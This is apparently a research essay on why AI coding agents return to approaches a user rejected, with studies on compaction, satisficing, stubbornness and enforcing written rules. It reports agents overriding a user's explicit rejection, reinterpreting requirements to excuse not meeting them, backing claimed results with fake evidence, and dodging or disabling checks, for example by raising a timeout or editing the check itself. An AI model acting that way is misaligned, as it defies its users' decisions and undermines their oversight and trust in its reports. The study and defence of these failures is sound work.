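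Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they compared each agent's failures with its own successes, they found the familiar pattern that failed runs were longer, by between 14.0% and 111.9% depending on the agent. The pattern reversed when they compared runs within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks.

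This doesn't show that extra steps help. Within a task, the successful and failed runs come from different agents, and the better agents may work more thoroughly. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing did solve more tasks. It would be cleaner to have the same agent attempt the same task many times, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each pair of agent and task. Their result shows that run length is a poor measure of looping, because a long run may mean that the agent is stuck, that the task is hard or that the agent is careful.

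Two of their runs, on the same bug in the astronomy library Astropy, each took 32 steps and included a series of failed edits. One agent, using the Kimi K2 model, read through the code before editing and eventually ended the series with a passing test. The other, using the much older GPT-4, began editing at step 1 and never recovered. A rule that stopped any agent after several failed edits might have ended both runs, including the one that was about to succeed.

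Newer models can also take many more steps without repeating themselves. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analyzed 143,209 benchmark runs, including runs by models from 2026. They measured the *unproductive tail*, the number of actions an agent takes after its last successful edit to non-test code or its last passing test. When they raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest setting to the highest they tested, the average run grew from 31.3 to 54.4 actions, while the tail became half an action shorter. More than half of the additional actions were spent exploring and reading code. However, an agent that kept making useless edits would also have a short tail, because the measure counts every successful edit as productive. Badertdinov and Golubev separately count failed attempts that exactly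 repeat the previous one, but neither measure would detect an agent that changes its code and goes back to an old idea.

The loops that Zhao and colleagues counted don't show whether looping causes runs to fail, either. They began after the annotators considered the run lost, which suggests that they wasted steps but did not cause the failure. But the annotators may have considered these runs lost because the agent kept looping, and a change of direction at step 15 might have saved some of them. Settling this would require an experiment that breaks some loops, leaves comparable ones alone and compares the outcomes.

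Sometimes an agent should have returned to an approach it had abandoned. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small fix but none of the 19 agents solved. In one of them, the best agent found the correct fix and then abandoned it. No user had rejected that fix, so the agent was free to return to it.

### What a count of returns would need

A useful count of how often agents loop should include only sessions where the agent had a chance to return to an approach the user had rejected. The agent has no such chance if the first alternative works or the user ends the session right after the rejection.

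The return rate can vary widely with the choice of denominator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone collects 1,000 sessions. Users reject an approach in 200 of them, the agent has a chance to return to the rejected approach in 50 of those, and it does so in 10. Returns then occur in 1% of all sessions, 5% of sessions with a rejection and 20% of sessions with a chance to return. A manager can use the 1% to estimate how often the problem will come up across a team's work. The 20% is better for comparing two agents, because it isn't lowered when an agent's users seldom reject anything.

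The 20% rate can also mislead in comparisons between agents. An agent that stops and asks the user after its first alternative fails will have few chances to return to a rejected approach, and those few may be the difficult ones. Its rate could look worse than a more careless agent's, even though its users see fewer returns. A comparison should therefore report the number of chances as well as the rate.

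Measuring the rate well would take a fairly large collection of sessions. If the true rate is near 20%, estimating it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 independent chances. If such chances arise in 5% of sessions, as in the example, that means about 5,000 sessions. The number needed would be higher in practice because sessions from the same user or repository resemble one another.

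*SWE-chat* is big enough to measure how often agents return to rejected approaches, and it records users' messages along with the agents' edits and commands. Its pushback labels could narrow the search, but people would still have to confirm each rejection and each return. They would also have to check a sample of the messages that the labelling model had not marked as pushback, to estimate how many rejections it missed. The count would still leave out sessions that users abandoned, which a company with complete logs of its own agents could include.

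## Why the rejected approach comes back

A ranking hypothesis accounts for the whole pattern. When the user rejects an approach, the model becomes less likely to choose it but can still do so. Each alternative that fails also becomes less likely, and after enough failures the rejected approach is again the most likely choice. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents that return to approaches a user has rejected, and several other causes could produce the same behavior. The experiments that help compare these explanations mostly studied question answering and bug fixing without a user. Some measured loops or unmet requirements, but none counted how often a model returned to a rejected approach.

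### The ranking explanation in numbers

In the intermittent test session, the agent's options are waiting for the invoice (R), the lock (A), the separate test data (B), and making the worker send a signal once it has written the invoice (C). The agent can also stop and ask the user. Suppose each option has a weight and the agent always picks the heaviest. A rejection multiplies R's weight by 0.1, and each failure multiplies the failed option's weight by 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such weights in a real agent.

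| Moment | R: wait | A: lock | B: separate data | C: signal | Ask the user | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | R |
| After the user rejects R | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | A |
| After A fails | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | B |
| After B fails | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.03 | R |

R's weight stays at 0.06 from the rejection onwards, so R comes back only because the weights above it have fallen. If the agent instead chose at random in proportion to the weights, R's chance would rise from 13% just after the rejection to 20% after A fails and 29% after B fails.

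Either of two changes would stop the agent from returning to R here. If R were excluded, the agent would pick C next, which would fix the race in this session. If asking the user had a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.03, the agent would still try A and B first but would then ask, because 0.07 is higher than R's 0.06.

A firmer rejection may only delay the return to R. If the rejection multiplied R's weight by 0.25, the agent would return to R as soon as A failed. If it multiplied R's weight by 0.08, the agent would try C first, then R if C also failed. With these weights, the agent would try R before asking the user unless the rejection cut R's weight to a twentieth of its original value or less.

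A real language model generates text piece by piece and has no list of weighted approaches, so the likelihood of an approach is spread over all the code that could implement it. A rejection may also affect some versions more than others. After step 5, for example, the model may be much less likely to write a fixed pause but almost as likely as before to write a retry helper.

### How far a prohibition lowers an option

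*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports the closest test of the first half of the hypothesis, that a prohibition makes an option less likely without removing it. Rana had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, complete 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" with a single word. Rana measured how likely the model was to give the expected word, then told it not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

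If the model had been less than 20% likely to give the word beforehand, it broke the ban in 5% of its answers. If it had been at least 80% likely, it broke the ban in 44%. Rana fitted a curve to the results, in which P₀ is the word's probability before the ban:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

At P₀ = 0.60, R's starting weight in the illustration, the curve gives about 22%. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so it predicts averages much better than single cases.

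The ban's effect varied too much for a constant factor such as 0.1 to describe it well. Among prompts where the word had been at least 80% likely, the ban lowered its probability by an average of 0.90 when the model's top answer complied, but by only 0.19 when it didn't. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because a model that still gives the word must assign it a high probability. In 27% of the failures the ban made the word more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the word, but this also happened in 13% of the successes. Rana concludes that in most failures the ban never takes effect.

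An agent in that state would probably repeat the rejected approach at once, which would violate the instruction but wouldn't count as a return. If the agent has tried two alternatives first, the rejection probably had some effect, and something must have changed since. The ranking hypothesis attributes that change to the failure of the alternatives. Rana's experiment includes no failed alternatives, so it doesn't test this second half of the hypothesis.

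Rana also counted only the exact word as a violation, so a model could describe Paris without naming it and still comply. Someone who rejects an approach also wants to rule out its equivalents, so the violation rates for banned words may understate how often a model would break a ban on an approach.

*Don't Say It!* (2026) compares three ways of forbidding words in the guessing game Taboo: asking the model to avoid them, blocking them while it writes, and suppressing the corresponding concepts inside the model. Blocking a word prevents the model from writing it, whereas asking only makes it less likely. A harness could block the word `sleep` in the same way, but the agent could still wait by reading the clock in a loop. To block an approach, the harness must be able to recognise it in new code.

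### The rejection is no longer in the context

If the harness has shortened the conversation and dropped the user's objection, the model can't take the objection into account. In the illustration, R's weight would rise from 0.06 back to 0.60, and the agent would return to R even with promising alternatives left. The ranking hypothesis, by contrast, predicts a return only after the better alternatives have failed.

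In the closest experiment, from *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked a model to fix any bugs in a short C++ program, then repeated the request on each result. They deliberately showed the model only the current code, with none of its earlier edits. They used 800 programs, 40 for each of 20 competition problems, and two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

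Many runs ended in a cycle in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes, in some cases alternating between a correct program and an incorrect one. These cycles were much more common when the model made one small edit at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini's small edits broke the code in 29.3% of the turns that started with working code, but repaired it in only 6.2% of the turns that started with broken code.

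The repetition was endless because the model always gave its most likely output and was given only the code, so once an earlier version reappeared, everything after it had to repeat too. How often earlier versions reappeared at all is the informative result. Wang-Lin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a model often has one preferred way of writing a program and gets confused by other correct versions. Such a preference would act like R's high starting weight.

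These loops don't involve a user. The experiment shows that a model without its history can undo and redo its own work, but neither it nor Tang and colleagues' figure for context loss shows how often a coding agent loses a user's rejection from its context.

### The constraints conflict

Sometimes the user's requirements leave the agent no acceptable option. Suppose the user in the intermittent test session had also told the agent at the start to change only the test files. Making the worker send a signal would require changing other files, waiting would repeat what the user rejected, and skipping the test would not fix it. An agent that tries these options in turn will violate a requirement each time, and the rejected approach may come back because it satisfies every requirement but one.

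In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied specification satisficing, in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They interrupted agents on 113 programming tasks just before the agents began to write code. In a message that claimed to come from the task's maintainers, they asked where the agent had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from the way the task stated it. The table gives counts of the reasons in the replies.

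| Reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 227 |

Conflict was the rarest reason with both models. Reinterpretation may matter more for rejections. In one task, the agent had to repair failed data fields while preserving the good ones, but it chose a design that could overwrite good fields and called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". An agent could justify the retry helper in the same way, by deciding that "waiting longer" refers only to fixed pauses.

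The agents appear to act on such reasons. When Wang and Zhang had GPT-5.6-Luna recheck each reported choice against the task description, it solved 50.22% of tasks, up from 44.25%, averaged over four runs. Asking it to look for mistakes in its plan made almost no difference, presumably because it didn't classify those choices as mistakes.

The counts are uncertain, partly because requesting such cases in the message may have prompted a few of them. The counts also include cases in which the agent was still undecided. Two AI tools sorted the replies, and a human checked only the items they disagreed on. An agent may also see a conflict where there is none. The study covers coding agents, but it measured unmet task requirements in runs without a user, so no user had rejected an agent's approach.

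### The agent holds on to a wrong diagnosis

An agent may return to a rejected approach because its diagnosis allows only one kind of fix. If the agent believes that the test fails because the worker is slow on a busy machine, it will keep proposing some form of waiting. The user's rejection rules out that fix but doesn't correct the diagnosis, unless the user also says what is wrong. The user did so at step 5 by writing "find the race".

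Zhao and colleagues examined benchmark runs without a user and found that the agents that kept repairing the wrong problem did not reconsider the cause. They recommend that agents check their diagnosis before continuing a repair. But nobody varied the evidence the agents saw, so these runs don't show how strongly a model holds on to a diagnosis when the evidence contradicts it.

In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence given to models in question answering. They studied contextual stubbornness, in which a model keeps its earlier answer although the supplied information supports a different one. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a short text supporting another answer. In some versions, a user also insisted on a third answer without supporting it.

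With the text alone, Qwen3.5-9B adopted the text's answer on 57.1% of 182 questions. When the user's claim was also present, it adopted the text's answer on 44.0% and the user's on 22.5%. On the remaining third, it kept its original answer or made some other mistake. Across the five models, the share of answers that followed the text when both were present ranged from 32.0% to 52.2%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for coding agents. The added texts are deliberately false, so a correct answer counts as stubbornness. A failing test is usually better evidence than an altered passage, and a model may well give it more weight.

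A rejection without a reason looks much like an unsupported opinion, and researchers have developed several methods to stop models from giving in to such opinions. A model that has learned to resist them might treat a rejection as one more opinion to weigh, although the user meant it as a decision. He and colleagues didn't test rejections. They did find that a method that filters opinions out of the prompt reduced the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B adopted the user's answer from 24.5% to 9.3%, but also reduced its use of the supplied texts from 50.5% to 31.3%.

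### The agent's own earlier text makes R likelier

After step 4, the context contains the code for the pause, any reasoning the agent wrote in favor of it, and a passing test. Language models tend to write text consistent with their context, so this material could make the model more likely to pick R whenever it chooses an approach again.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, showed it advice presented as another model's, and asked for a final answer. The prompt displayed the model's first answer in half the conditions and hid it in the other half. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when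 it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model abandoned that answer in 74.5% of cases, so it wasn't simply copying. They also found an effect in the opposite direction, with the model giving contradicting advice 2 to 2.6 times the weight that the laws of probability would justify. This evidence suggests that an agent would give in quickly when a user objects, and that its earlier text would have to outweigh the objection later for the rejected approach to return. The experiment had only one round of advice, so it can't show whether the effect of an objection wears off.

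Results from He and colleagues give some further support. In a second version of their test, the model answered the question before it saw the false text and the user's claim. Three of the five models then followed the text less often than when everything came in one prompt, by 13 to 21 percentage points. The other two followed it slightly more often. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the earlier answer may not be the only reason for the change.

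A model's mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of very large models, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors. The study also reports the effect in agents on household, web shopping and general assistant tasks, though not in coding agents.

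The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Because many current coding agents use reasoning models, this result is fairly strong evidence against this explanation. It isn't conclusive, because Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and a coding agent has to, since its earlier work is in the files it is editing. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover.

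Studies of repeated debugging are closer to coding work. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) had 18 models correct their own solutions to short programming problems and measured how much each further attempt contributed. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn describe the decline as E(t) = E₀·e^(−λt), where E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t the number of attempts and λ the rate of decay, so effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so its effectiveness halved about every 1.5 attempts.

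Effectiveness would fall even if each attempt started fresh, because the easy bugs get fixed first and later attempts face harder ones. This decline therefore doesn't prove that the models were stuck in their own earlier text. A better test is to clear the history and start again from the original problem, and Adnan and Kuhn report that doing so at the right moment can restore effectiveness. The models they tested are old, and one of the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eventually solved every problem, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents.

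In a session with a user, clearing the history would delete the user's rejection of R along with the agent's own arguments for it. In the illustration, the agent would start again with R at 0.60.

### Training that rewards finishing

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, such as code that passes the tests. If training rewards passing tests but gives nothing for a sensible question, the model will probably learn to favor almost any finished solution over asking. In the illustration, asking would get a low weight, while R would keep a high one because it makes the test pass.

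No experiment discussed here tests this cause. A test would train two versions of a model, one with a reward for asking at the right time and one without, and compare how often each returns to rejected approaches. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) put obstacles in the way of coding agents on 102 tasks and tried adding automatic retries, but it used the same model throughout, so it can't show what training contributed. It shows why developers might want a persistent agent. When the agent lost its working environment only briefly, it recovered in all 102 runs without the added retries. When the loss came late in the run and the harness retried automatically, nothing worked after the first retry in any of the 101 runs.

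Some of Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with a pressure to finish. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent backed a claimed result with fake evidence. In 84% of those runs, it first did so at or after the step from which the run no longer recovered. An agent that has run out of real solutions and has learned to finish anyway would behave like this, but so would one that had misread its own results. The annotators saw only what the agents wrote and did, so they couldn't be sure which explanation was right.

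Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could be one reason why reasoning models are not influenced by their earlier errors, because it trains them to complete the task rather than merely continue the text. If so, the same training could make an agent less likely to repeat a rejected approach just because it appears in the agent's earlier text, but more likely to return to one in order to finish the task.

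### Telling the causes apart

The table below lists signs to look for after confirming that an agent has returned to a rejected approach. The third column gives a suggested rerun, which starts from the context recorded just before the return and changes one thing. Judging the effect of that change takes several runs with it and several without it, because the same model can choose differently on identical input.

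| Cause | Sign in the record | Change for a rerun | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| R outranks what is left | The rejection is in the context, and R comes back only after the likelier alternatives have failed | Remove the record of the failures | One-word answers |
| Rejection missing | The text sent to the model just before the return lacks the rejection | Put the rejection back | Bug-fixing models without a history |
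| Conflicting constraints | The agent drops alternatives because they break other instructions, even if the tests pass | Relax one of the other constraints | Coding agents, with task requirements instead of rejections |
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent names the same cause after each failure and never checks it | Add a result that disproves the diagnosis | Coding agents for repairs to the wrong problem; question answering for resistance to evidence |
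| The agent's earlier text | The new version reuses names, code or arguments from the rejected one | Remove the agent's text about R and keep the rejection | Question answering, running totals and repeated debugging |
| Reward for finishing | The agent never asks, and its report stresses the passing test | State that a question is an acceptable way to end | No direct test |

The best place to start is the text sent to the model, because it shows for certain whether the rejection was there. The chat window may not match that text, since the harness can shorten the conversation without changing what the user sees. Other evidence is weaker, including the reasons an agent gives before or after an edit, which can be incomplete or wrong.

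In the intermittent test session, the user objected to waiting only fourteen steps before the agent returned to it, so the objection was probably still in the context. The test still failed with the lock and with the separate test data, but neither fix broke another instruction, which is evidence against a conflict between instructions. The two fixes also assume different causes, so the agent wasn't attached to a single diagnosis.

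The ranking, the agent's earlier text and a reward for finishing all remain possible explanations, and the record alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Removing the agent's messages about the pause would test the influence of its earlier text. Telling the agent that it may end with a question is a less decisive test, because this should reduce returns to the rejected approach whether the cause is the ranking or a reward for finishing. In the illustration, this instruction raises the weight of asking from 0.03 to 0.07, which helps whether the weight was low because of training or for some other reason.

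## Recording what the user has rejected

A record of rejected approaches can restore the user's objection when the text sent to the model no longer contains it. An agent may also return to a rejected approach because everything else has failed. A reminder may make that less likely, but only a check that blocks the edit can prevent it.

### What to write down

An entry should let an agent that never saw the session recognise the approach in new code. For the intermittent test, it could look like this:

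```text
R-001  Waiting longer for the invoice              Status: rejected

User's words   "do not fix this by waiting longer, find the race"
Approach       Giving the worker more time before the test reads the
               invoice. Inferred: this covers fixed pauses, repeated checks,
               reruns and longer timeouts, but not waiting for a signal that
               the worker sends after writing the invoice.
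Reason         Not given.
Scope          The test that places an order and loads its invoice.
               The user did not mention other tests.
Decided        By the user, 14 September 2026, step 5.
Ask again if   The worker has no way to report that the invoice is there.
Instead        Find out why the read can happen before the write, and make
               the read depend on the write.
Tried since    Lock around the database access, step 9: test still fails.
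               Separate test data, step 14: test still fails.
```

The record keeps the user's words next to the interpretation because the interpretation may be wrong. If the user gave no reason, "Not given" is better than a plausible guess, because an agent in a later session would mistake the guess for the user's own reason and might drop the rejection once that reason no longer applied. The scope line keeps an objection to polling in one test from becoming a ban on polling throughout the project. When the "Ask again if" condition is met, the agent should ask the user before going ahead.

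Two published formats have similar fields. *AgentGuard* (2026), a method for turning mistakes in agents' trajectories into rules, gives each rule the fields When, DoNot, Unless, Instead and ApplyAt, where ApplyAt is the stage of work where the rule applies. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) turns code review comments into rules, and records each rule's scope, rationale, date and source comment. Neither format has a field for reopening. Rules about mistakes may not need one, but a rejection is a decision the user may reverse.

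The wording can be checked against a standard from the benchmark *Harness-IF* (2026), which uses only rules narrow enough for a judge to mark as pass, fail or not applicable from the evidence of a run. "Find the race" would not meet that standard, but the approach line above probably would.

One objection to writing any of this down is that naming a forbidden option can make it more likely, as happened with some of Rana's prompts. The best evidence from coding agents is indirect. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 35 bug-fixing tasks with a file of 18 rules, removing one rule at a time. Removing any of three rules lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised it by more than five points, and all four were positive instructions,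 such as "follow code style". The remaining 11 made little difference.

This support is weak because only one of the individual effects was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The study also counted only solved tasks, so it can't show that the agent avoided what the prohibitions named. Its results do make it less likely that prohibitions generally harm an agent's work. A cautious writer can still describe the rejected approach in words instead of pasting in the rejected code, and always fill in the "Instead" field.

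### Where to keep it

Keeping the rejection in the conversation takes no effort and preserves the user's exact words, but it can be lost when the harness shortens the conversation (compaction). *Lost in Compaction* studied instructions meant to hold for the rest of a session, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The compaction methods it tested kept only 17% of them on average. The tests included ordinary chats and research tasks, so the figure may differ for coding sessions. In *Governance Decay*, agents reliably obeyed constraints they could see and broke them after compaction had removed them. Agents may also stop following prohibitions that are still in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, though other models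 may behave differently.

A harness can avoid part of this problem by choosing what to discard. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes one that keeps the user's messages and first removes old actions whose effects are already saved. The user's message "find the race" would then stay in the context, which may be enough for a rejection that matters only until the session ends.

A project instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex, lasts longer. The harness loads it at the start of every session, and everyone who works on the project shares it. It suits rejections that apply across the project, such as a library the team has ruled out. The entry about the invoice test would be a poor fit, because the agent would also read it during unrelated work, such as changing the shop's logo.

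A separate log has room for local entries, with their reasons and history. But the agent has to read it, and how it does so may affect how much weight it gives the entries. Models learn in training to prioritize users' instructions over text that tools return, so that a hostile web page can't redirect them. If the agent opens the log itself, the user's rejection arrives as tool output. The harness can avoid this by inserting the relevant entries as a message, or the instruction file can say that the log contains the user's decisions and the agent must follow them. Nobody appears to have compared these options for rejections.

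### Whether agents follow written rules

An instruction file can override the conventions in the existing code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention while the code used another. For example, the file might prescribe `print` statements where the code used logging. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. Each of the 16 kinds of convention was tested in both directions, so a general preference for logging, for instance, could not explain the results. Each agent worked on each project twice under normal conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total.

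Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file and only 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent giving instructions priority over tool output, since it sees the code only as tool output, when it opens files. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, because they didn't test the same rule delivered as tool output.

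Agents did much worse in an experiment with larger tasks. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Cline, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine tasks that each needed between 500 and 5,000 lines of code. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were in AGENTS.md and it had no further help. A single violation anywhere in a session counted as failing that rule. Some rules also required an action at the right moment, such as asking the user before introducing a new color. Choosing between `print` and logging in a small project is much easier, which probably accounts for most of the gap between 51% and 90%.

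The accumulated-rules framework appears even more successful. A team that maintained more than 35 services added rules to a shared instruction file whenever a review revealed a mistake that could recur. Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the file grew from 5 to 18 behavioral rules, plus code standards and a checklist. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* tracked nine kinds of error and found no recurrence in 74 "session-exposures" after the team added the relevant rules.

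But the team had no comparison group, so the errors might not have recurred even without the rules. The team also seems to have counted every session after a rule was written as an exposure. Some sessions were spent reviewing code or investigating incidents, where the agent may have had no chance to make the error. The count therefore has the same weakness as a return rate that includes sessions where the agent had no chance to return to a rejected approach.

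None of these studies measured how often agents return to approaches a user has rejected. Xu and Wu measured compliance in test runs where no user objected, as did Ma and colleagues. The framework's team counted repeated mistakes in its own work.

### Showing every entry or retrieving the relevant ones

Loading the whole record every time is simple and includes every entry. Retrieval keeps the list short and can present an entry just when the agent is choosing what to do, but it misses a relevant entry if the search doesn't connect related terms such as "retry helper" and "waiting longer".

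DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, argues for retrieval in a post about Cline. For each request, the agent would look up the relevant policies, resolve conflicts between them or ask the user, and put the result at the top of the prompt. DAPLab calls the final step enforcement, although the model can still fail to follow a policy placed there. The post reports that the approach worked for its writer but gives no measurements.

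Ma and colleagues did report measurements for Zoro, the system they built at the same university. After the coding agent writes a plan, a second model attaches the relevant rules to each step. If the user marks a rule as strict, the agent can't complete the step until it submits evidence that it followed the rule. For a rule marked as testable, the agent must also run a test. Ma and colleagues ran each of their nine tasks once under four conditions.

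| Condition | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks each step as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Plan also includes the relevant rules | 68% | 61% |
| Agent must also prove that it followed them | 80% | 77% |

The full system followed rules significantly better than every other condition, but the differences in completed features were not significant. The largest improvement was in what Ma and colleagues call process rules, which govern what the agent does while it works, such as running a migration after changing a database schema. Compliance with these rose from 35% to 87%, compared with 59% to 75% for rules about how the code should look. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent can pick up coding conventions from the existing code, but process rules leave no trace in it. Rejections usually leave no trace in the code either,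 so compliance with them might improve in the same way.

The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary use, and some of the gain may come from the additional checking rather than from the rules in the plan. The agent also supplies the evidence of its own compliance, so an agent that had concluded that a retry helper isn't "waiting longer" could submit the helper as proof. Ma and colleagues found that in many of the remaining failures, the agent followed the wording of a vague rule but missed its purpose.

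The length of a list alone does less harm than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code between 0 and 50 rules, and it solved about 59% to 67% of tasks, a share that did not decline as the number of rules grew. They measured solved tasks, not whether the agent followed the rules, so it may have ignored many of the 50.

Conflicting rules are a more serious problem, and even a short file can contain them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word file that unintentionally included two incompatible rules. One required an extra safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three of four agents followed the second rule. Codex CLI added the safeguard and scored 67.7% on hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file. Each combination had only one run, so the size of the drop is uncertain,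 but the cause is clear enough from the code.

Narrowing a rule's scope usually resolves a conflict between rules. In the accumulated-rules project, one rule required the agent to dispose of every disposable object, while another forbade it to dispose of a certain kind of network client, so the team narrowed the first rule. *AgentGuard* merges two rules only if they govern the same decision under equivalent conditions and prescribe the same response. Otherwise, it keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. Similarly, a rejection record should keep two objections to "waiting" in different tests separate unless the user says they are the same decision.

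### Which rejections a program can enforce

A check can block an edit or command only if the rejection is in a form that a program can test. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts instruction files into such checks. If the file forbids a command, the system intercepts the command before it runs. It checks rules about code by parsing the source files, and rules about project structure by examining which parts import which. A language model judges rules that depend on the code's purpose, and its verdicts produce only warnings because they are less certain. The same division works for rejected approaches.

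| What the user rejected | Possible check | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running a certain command | Intercept the command and refuse it | The agent starts the same work through another script |
| Adding a library | Refuse changes that add or import it | The agent copies the library's code into the project |
| Fixed pauses in a test | Search the parsed code for calls that pause | The agent waits in another way, or has a legitimate reason to pause |
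| Waiting longer in any form | A model compares the edit with the entry and warns | The model may misjudge the edit in either direction |
| A solution that is "too complicated" | None that is reliable | Only the user can say what is too complicated |

For the invoice test, a check for pauses takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import ast

def find_pauses(source):
    return [node.lineno for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
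            if isinstance(node, ast.Call)
            and ast.unparse(node.func) == "time.sleep"]
```

This check catches the code from step 4 and the retry helper from step 19, since the helper pauses for a tenth of a second between attempts. But it would miss the helper if the agent imported `sleep` under another name, or a setting that reruns the failed test five times. It would also block a legitimate pause in a test that checks whether a login expires.

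A test of behavior checks more directly for what the user objected to. The harness could delay the worker by ten seconds and run the invoice test again. The pause and the retry helper would both fail because they give up after five seconds, while a test that waits for the worker's signal would pass. An agent could get past this check by raising its limit to twenty seconds, and a good solution with a five-second safety timeout would fail unfairly, so it makes sense to vary the delay and treat a failure as a warning.

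Sharma evaluated ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks, with instruction files generated from each project's own documentation. With ContextCov's checks, 88.3% of the final patches contained no violation, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file and 50.3% when a language model reviewed its work. This comparison favors ContextCov because the same checks gave the agent feedback and determined whether its final patch contained a violation. The agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with the checks and 53.0% with only the file, so the checks don't seem to have made it worse at fixing bugs.

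The checks do make mistakes, though. Human reviewers judged about 83% of 384 violations reported in existing code to be correct. ContextCov deliberately interprets unclear rules broadly because developers can add exceptions later. For example, it treats "use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers everywhere. This default is questionable for rejected approaches because an overly broad block could stop the solution that the user asked for, so hard blocks are best kept for narrow, unambiguous entries.

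When a check blocks something, the error message should include the entry's "Instead" line. Similarly, when ContextCov refuses a forbidden build command, it tells the agent which output to look at instead. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the check or the decision it enforces, because it could then remove the restriction and continue with the rejected approach.

### Remembering failed attempts

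The last field of the sample entry lists the alternatives that failed. Without such a list, a new session may try the lock again. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model make five independent attempts at each of 300 repository issues. For 198 issues that the model never solved, they compared the files that each attempt changed. On average, the files that two attempts both changed made up 84% of the files that either changed, and on 93 issues every attempt changed the same files. This doesn't prove that the attempts used the same approach, because two different repairs can change the same file, and that file may have been the right one to change.

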